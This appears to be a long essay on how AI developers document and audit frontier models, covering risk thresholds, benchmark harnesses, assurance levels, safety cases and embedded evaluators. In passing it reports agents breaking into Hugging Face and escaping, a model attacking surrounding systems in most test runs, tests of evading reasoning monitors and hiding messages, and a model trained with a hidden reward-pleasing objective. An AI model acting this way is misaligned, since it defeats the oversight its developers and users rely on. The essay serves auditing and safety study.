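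The classifier also had access to the model's results on thousands of individual questions, which a reader of a published profile wouldn't have. The reader would have eighteen numbers, which would allow only the rougher comparison of abilities with demands.

Someone who read only *ADeLe*, Microsoft's web page summarising the method, would expect more of it than the preprint supports. The page gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct. The version later published in *Nature* may include a separate accuracy figure.

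### Adding tendencies to abilities

None of the 18 dimensions would help an auditor estimate whether Mythos 5 would delete folders without permission, because that depends on what the model tends to do. A stronger tendency isn't always better. An agent can be so cautious that it asks permission for every step and never finishes, or so bold that it deletes the wrong files.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) deals with this by giving each task an ideal range for a tendency. A model is likely to succeed if its tendency falls within that range. Adding ratings of tendency to ratings of ability improved predictions of performance, including on benchmarks not used to develop the method. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to 28 tendencies on a scale from −3 to +3, with rubrics and artificial test questions for each.

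The researchers created models with different tendencies by instructing language models to behave at particular levels. A model prompted to act boldly may not resemble one that became bold in training. The method also predicts task success, and a bold agent could succeed while doing damage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* leaves long tasks and social situations, where tendencies probably matter more, to future work.

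The profile is also long. It has 46 numbers, for 18 abilities and 28 tendencies, and few readers could keep them all in mind.

### Risk levels

A risk level commits the developer to act, unlike a profile, which leaves the decision to the reader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the principle behind the company's original policy was "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

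| Level | Developer | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| High | OpenAI | Amplify existing routes to severe harm |
| Critical | OpenAI | Open up new routes to severe harm |
| CB-1 | Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known chemical or biological weapons |
| CB-2 | Anthropic | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing novel chemical or biological weapons |

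At OpenAI, a High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one must also have them during development. These general definitions come from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and each area of risk has its own criteria. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
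- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Anthropic's two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, differ in who gets help and with what. A student who follows a known recipe needs different help from a state laboratory that wants a new weapon, so a model could approach one threshold without getting much closer to the other. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic concluded that its successor, Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2.

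The developers make these judgements themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders reviews safeguards and recommends action. Outside testers can contribute evidence, but the company that wants to release the model decides what counts as "many" systems or "significant" help.

The developers also write and revise the definitions. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August, after its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to Critical.

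### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Early results were good enough that the company could no longer show that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, but it hadn't established that Astra met it.

Even so, OpenAI tightened controls on network access and on the model's weights, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

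Acting before the evidence is complete makes sense when failing to act would be much worse than acting unnecessarily. If leaving a Critical model unprotected would be 100 times as bad as tightening the controls, tighter controls are worth having whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1%. A developer can therefore be right to tighten controls because it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

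The phrase is less useful to outsiders because it gives no probability. Developers could use it truthfully whether they put the chance at 5% or 80%. Weak tests can also lead to it as easily as a strong model can, since a developer that had run no tests couldn't rule anything out.

### What a threshold hides

Risk levels, like the refusal threshold that model C only just met, can separate models that are nearly the same. If an assessor decided that "many" systems meant ten, a model that could break into nine would be High and one that could break into ten would be Critical. Noise in test scores makes this worse. If two equally able models are exactly at the threshold, and each has an even chance of scoring above it, they will get different levels half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

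A single risk level can also cover very different models. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and only a small group of vetted customers got access at first. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra is a general-purpose model and much more widely available, though OpenAI restricts its most advanced hacking abilities. Because Critical is the top level, every stronger successor will get the same rating unless OpenAI adds a higher level.

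A reader might also mistake a model's risk level for an overall judgement of danger. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and built a test in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra, which has the higher rating of Critical, never did. The ratings are still correct, because they concern what each model could do rather than what it chose to do in this test.

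Grades resemble risk levels but usually don't oblige anyone to act. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, grades AI systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by how often they give unsafe answers to hazardous prompts. Most of the grades are relative to a set of reference models, so a system graded "Good" is about as safe as those models but may not be safe enough for a hospital. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A company could get a good letter grade and still release a model that does badly on AILuminate. Both kinds of grade differ from assurance levels, which describe how far to trust an audit.

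### Layered summaries

Some developers present the same material in layers to make their documentation both short and complete. A reader starts with a brief overview, moves to a fuller account of anything that matters to them, and can continue to the test results. For Astra, for example, OpenAI published *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a numbered list of the most important things to know, and a system card that opens with numbered claims before the detailed chapters.

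This is only as good as the link between each claim and its evidence. Four of OpenAI's main claims about Astra differ greatly in how far an outsider can trace them to their evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI describes | What a reader has to accept or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity | A perfect score on ExploitBench, tests on newer flaws, and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Whether these successes amount to "many" systems |
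| Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model | No attempts to attack surrounding systems or to get round a blocked action in two new tests | Whether it behaves as well outside tests |
| Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring | How often it would do so without instructions |
| OpenAI monitors all outside use in which Astra can use tools | A description of the monitoring system | Whether the system works as described |

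The first claim is fairly easy to trace, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. ExploitBench tests attacks on known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra discovered two unknown flaws during this work. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. These results are alarming, but they cover only a few systems. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't safely publish until the flaws are fixed.

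OpenAI's opening summary is also worded more loosely than the formal threshold. The threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", but the summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which would cover a model that needed a person's help with some steps. An auditor who read only the summary might not realise how demanding the threshold is.

For the second claim, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives Sol's rate of attempted attacks as 56%, but its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what seems to be the same test. The figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Astra's rate is zero in both, so the comparison hardly changes, but a reader who wants to know how badly Sol behaved has to check a more detailed layer of documentation to find out which figure to use.

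OpenAI handles the third claim better. In the overview, OpenAI explains beside the finding that the result rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A reader who stops there will have a fair idea of what the result means. The system card's summary also refers readers to the alignment chapter for how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits the results.

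A traceable claim can still be false. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the card on LessWrong, mostly accepts six of the card's claims but considers others unjustified, including the claim that Astra can't hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The reviewer also thinks some of the model's better behaviour in tests may be a warning sign rather than good news. This kind of disagreement is possible only because the evidence is available beneath the summary.

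Anthropic uses headings in a similar way. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with the set of safeguards the company chose for the model, and the contents list leads to sections on how it made that choice and what it concluded about each risk. Its risk report on Opus 4.6 has separate headings for the danger, the models concerned, the safeguards and an overall assessment. Using the same headings for every danger would make omissions easy to spot.

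A layered summary can still mislead most readers if its top layer contains an error, because most read no further. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card, for example, gave the wrong level of misalignment risk.

### A trading card for GPT-6 Astra

Campsie and colleagues shortened the documentation the most. They wanted to see whether the most useful parts of hundreds of pages would fit on a card the size of a Pokémon card, and their website, Free Systems, now has 28 of these cards. Astra's card has "CAP 99" beside the model's name, a few sentences of description and a short list of scores. It includes a note that Astra still leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes, the sort of weakness an average would hide.

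The first score on the card is 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends partly on how few moves the player needs compared with people. The 99.9 is genuine, but Astra's best score is 62.7% in the set-up that the benchmark's creators use to compare models from different companies.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features designed by its developer. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays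 available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but effort matters much less than the harness. At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points. With the Provider Adapter, changing the effort never changes the score by more than 3.2 points. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best Standard run.

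On the trading card, the label beside the score reads "Interactive reasoning · human-relative efficiency". That is a fair description of what the benchmark measures, but it omits the harness. When Campsie and colleagues introduced the cards, they warned that companies often report the same benchmark with different tools or settings, which can make scores hard to compare directly.

The omission matters most when someone compares two models, which is what trading cards are for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which the two models are 54.9 points apart. The other 37.2 points of the reported gap come from giving Astra better memory and choosing the effort setting at which it scored best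 with that memory. Sol would also have benefited from better memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large improvement from keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

Astra's 99.9% score is more relevant to a company that will run it with OpenAI's memory features, while its 62.7% score is a better starting point for one choosing between Astra and a rival. However, ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. The card could serve both companies by printing "99.9 with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7 without".

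## The case for direct access and a reasoned argument

Even if the trading card listed both of Astra's scores, a buyer would not know how Astra performs with another company's memory software until someone ran the test. People who think documents can never be enough argue that auditors are nearly always in this position, because the developer chose which questions to answer before the auditor arrived. They conclude that auditors must be able to put new questions to both the system and the company.

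### Questions the developer didn't ask

Suppose a system card reports that an AI agent deleted no files without permission in 500 simulated office tasks. Even if real tasks were exactly like the simulated ones, zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. A firm that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a day could see it delete files without permission up to six times a day. An auditor with access to the agent could run another 50,000 tasks to narrow the estimate. They could also test it with a nearly full disk, an impatient user or two folders with the same name. An auditor who had only the card couldn't find out what happens in these cases.

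Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest argument for access. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company that checks its own work. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part of a company correctly and wrongly takes it to represent the whole. They describe four:

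- The auditor examines the best-behaved version of a model, while staff or particular customers use a riskier one.
- The company changes the instructions, filters or tools after the audit.
- Components that are safe alone become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps with it as an agent working through many small steps.
- The public product is secure but the servers holding the model's weights aren't, so a thief could run the model without any of its filters.

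Even an accurate card could lead its reader into any of these errors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, but their examples don't depend on anyone's motives. A developer could make the same mistakes about its own products.

### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested what auditors can find with different kinds of access. They gave a language model an undesirable objective and asked four teams to investigate the model.

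The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a set of odd habits.

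The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used several methods, including searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

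Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, since the teams also differed in their members. The task was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data included documents that described the flaws. If a model acquired an objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents. The experiment also didn't include a team that had only a system card. Still, the team that failed could ask the model anything it liked, which is much more than a reader of a system card can do. Asking new questions may not be enough if the auditor can't see how the developer made the system.

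### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they can support. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Typical access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor could miss | Length and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Prompts to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
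| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sustained concealment | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and computing records; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Whether the company has hidden a major training run or misrepresented its safeguards | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Years; several million dollars annually |
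| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is complying, even if it is actively trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Continuous; several million dollars annually |

A high level means readers can trust the conclusion, which might be that the company's safeguards are terrible. A lower level can be adequate for a system that can do little harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

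The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, if the company says it tested the released version, the auditor mostly accepts this. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

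They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Assessments were usually snapshots of a model, with little attention to how the company made decisions. They considered METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk to be among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

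Anthropic has since given METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees for a study published in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That access resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1. But METR was mainly studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so the study isn't an AAL-2 audit of the company's safety.

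### What a safety case adds

Access provides evidence, but someone still has to explain what that evidence shows. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers do this with a safety case, an argument from the evidence that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to make such arguments.

A small safety case might concern an accounting firm that wants an AI agent to tidy its shared folders. The top claim is that the agent is safe enough for this job, and three smaller claims support it:

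- The agent rarely deletes a file without permission. Evidence: it did so in two of 1,000 simulated tasks.
- Staff can restore a deleted file. Evidence: they succeeded in all 50 practice attempts.
- The firm uses the same version and settings as the tests. Evidence: the software's configuration records.

The argument combines these claims into an estimate of risk. Suppose the agent deletes a file in 0.2% of tasks, and all 50 attempts to restore a file succeed. Those 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the firm would permanently lose a file in at most 0.2% × 6% of tasks, or roughly one in 8,000. The firm can then decide whether to accept that risk.

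The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. An auditor who saw this assumption would ask whether the agent can also delete the backups. If it can, a single mistake could destroy both copies. The true rate of permanent loss might then be close to one in 500, and the conclusion would be wrong even though every test result was correct.

A list of results would include the two deletions and the 50 successful restorations. It wouldn't show that the firm's safety depended on the agent being unable to reach the backups, so a reader would have no particular reason to ask about that. An auditor who has the written argument knows which permission to check, and with direct access can check it in a few minutes.

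A safety case can also mislead, because the developer usually writes it and may leave out an inconvenient possibility or make a large claim on weak evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and a developer can show that its argument is defensible only if someone competent challenges it.

### Risk Reports under attack

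Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this format. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the August 2026 edition is divided by type of risk and by how harm might occur. For each risk, it covers the models' capabilities and behaviour, the existing safeguards and the remaining danger. The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. A critic can reject one and work out how that affects the rest, which makes the argument much more useful to them than a table of scores.

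METR has critiqued Anthropic's sabotage risk reports several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw both the full and redacted drafts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, judged the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis. METR thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but could improve the report with further analysis in places. It reviewed the February and March versions, and METR (2026) describes how the two reviews differed.

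METR's next review was harsher. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The risk could still have been low, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. A reader with only the rating "very low" couldn't have judged the argument separately from the conclusion. METR also had non-public material, so an outsider with only the published report would have found it harder to criticise.

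However, outside review isn't automatic. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but hadn't.

OpenAI took up the idea in September, after the Hugging Face attack and another escape by one of its agents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

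The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. They ask developers, among other things, to:

- remove tasks that reward a model for cheating
- track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which training can't proceed
- have strong models attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments that are supposed to contain them
- keep tamper-proof records of what agents do
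- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically when something looks dangerous

These are sensible precautions, but listing them has the same weakness as listing results. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why they are enough, and what would contain the model if, for example, the sandbox and the monitor failed together. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure that following them would be enough, but thought it would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

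By November, OpenAI said it had put its earlier aspirations into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use and then to release.

### Questioning the people who build the system

An auditor may find that nobody at the company fully understands the system either. AI now writes at least three-quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. If the staff who approve a change don't understand it, a longer document from them won't help an auditor understand it.

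Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors examine a company's staff. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies the records. The people responsible then explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much as a student defends a thesis. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers.

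Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to understand the design, code and process deeply and to be reasonably familiar with the findings. At least one of them must be able to answer questions on each important point. The auditor asks follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers, and tries to establish what people understood when they approved the work, before they had time to prepare for questions. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show they understand it.

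The auditor can check a random sample of contributions instead of examining them all. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only one in 20 would fail, the same confidence takes 90 audits. Random sampling is therefore a good way to detect a loss of understanding across a whole company, but it is likely to miss a single team that has lost track of something dangerous.

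This is still a proposal. Its empirical support comes from open-source AI projects, where Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. That suggests people are paying less attention, though the comment rate doesn't measure what they understand.

With some changes, the method could test people who read documentation. An examiner might give ten auditors the Fable 5 card for a day, then ask each what the model would do with a nearly full disk, which result they based their answer on and what evidence would change their mind. The second and third questions would help separate readers who had understood something general about the model from those who had remembered a relevant passage or guessed well.

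Such an experiment would need two changes to the procedure. Real auditors keep the document open and often use AI to search it, so some participants should be able to do both. The examiners also shouldn't know which version each participant read, since fluent talkers can seem to understand more than they do.

The proposal by Bodkin and colleagues doesn't require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do so. A team could therefore pass its comprehension audit without being able to say why its model sometimes deletes files. Readers could hardly learn the reason from a document that team wrote, though they might still learn when the deletions tend to happen.

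### Evaluators inside the companies

Comprehension audits need auditors who spend months inside a company, and this has become more realistic since September 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later in September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to independent auditors.

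Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

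In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR then the only one at the top. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

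OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get the same access as an employee.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI, first stage |
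|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block METR's assessments | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
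| What evaluators can say about redactions | That they occurred, and whether METR thinks them justified | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo's assignment resembles a safety case. It will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The answers depend on each other. If the monitors can't detect the reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is much less reassuring.

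Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction matters because employees often know where to look, and some may already be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees not long after Altman's pledge. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

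Companies can withdraw access that they granted voluntarily, so some of the debate is now about legislation. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would adopt the approach of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then prevent states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that the plan would also strengthen the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main public evaluator of advanced models. How much a federal law would help auditors depends largely on whether it gave them a right to examine systems and records or only required companies to send them more documents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027.

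### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

At $300,000 to $600,000 each, AAL-1 audits of five major releases would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but a school choosing a chatbot could not afford it, and perhaps neither could a small developer. Because one audit can serve thousands of customers, the stronger objection is about who pays. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its work, but it accepts model access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates.

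Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies in other industries let outsiders examine sensitive material on monitored computers or in closed rooms, and AI companies could do the same. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but by January 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These methods prevent leaks through the auditor, but they don't settle how much the auditor can then tell others.

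There are also very few people to do the work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a company like Anthropic. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives the METR team as much to read as an employee has, including risk reviews, incident reports and training records, so the team could spend most of its time keeping up.

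This is the problem of the 300-page card on a much larger scale. Embedded auditors can at least ask a colleague where the important material is, and they could use a good safety case to decide which assumptions to check first. But they still have to choose what to ignore, and outsiders will have trouble judging whether they chose well.

### The audit's own summary

Most people who rely on an audit will never see the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. The hospital buyer would still be relying on a document, but its conclusions would come from someone other than the developer.

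In a November study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and worsen the risks METR was worried about.

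That reason may well be sound, but readers can't tell, because the evidence is in the parts they can't see. They have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have trusted Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less reason to flatter the company, and it would be a larger one if a second auditor saw the same material and independently reached a conclusion.

Summaries also tend to overstate what an audit established. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with people who think a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a properly limited AAL-1 finding, in which an auditor with three weeks and access only through the model's public-style interface found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A sales brochure could shorten this to "independently audited for cybersecurity". Putting the assurance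 level beside the conclusion would make such overstatement harder, as would having the finding expire as soon as the company gives the system a new tool or relaxes a filter.

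## Experiments on how people use the documents

Supporters of long documents and supporters of short ones make different assumptions about what readers can do, and experiments can test those assumptions. A few studies bear on them, but most measured something easier to measure than understanding, such as how well people wrote, how confident they felt or what they downloaded.

### Emails about a supermarket checkout

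*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of a short document with a fuller one. Its participants were 235 people in the United States, recruited through the online panel Prolific: 65 software developers who used AI daily, 65 compliance experts in legal roles, and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race.

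Each participant read about two imaginary systems. One let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, which the EU's AI Act treats as high risk. The other read number plates in the supermarket's car park, which counts as limited risk. Participants got a card for one system and a report for the other, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words after reading each. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against adoption. Members of the public wrote to the company using the system to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

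The card and the report covered the same subjects, including the system's data, accuracy, benefits, risks and certificates. The card used short phrases, put each risk beside the measures meant to reduce it, and used a grid to show whom the risk affected. The report described all this in longer prose.

Two of the researchers then rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used.

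| Group | Quality with report | Quality with card | Effect size | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1.33 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.19 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 0.91 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The effect size is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. Bogucka and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from the averages and spreads they give. Researchers conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large, so the card had a large effect on quality in all three groups. Its effect on time was much smaller, between 0.24 and 0.43 by the same calculation, because some people took far longer than others with either document.

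Participants also found the card easier to use. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, while members of the public gave them 63 and 49. For this task, 58% of developers, 58% of compliance experts and 70% of the public preferred the card. People who had advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than those who had recommended one. Perhaps they wanted more detail to support an objection, though the study can't confirm that.

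### What a better email shows

The rating scale rewarded some things an auditor needs. To get a 3, the writer of an email had to explain what the system was for, make a clear recommendation, and mention at least two risks and two measures tied to particular risks. To get a 5, the writer had to discuss all the main risks in order of importance, or find new ones. One writer who got a 5 argued that "latest security patches" were too weak a protection for biometric data and that a rogue employee could misuse it whatever the safeguards.

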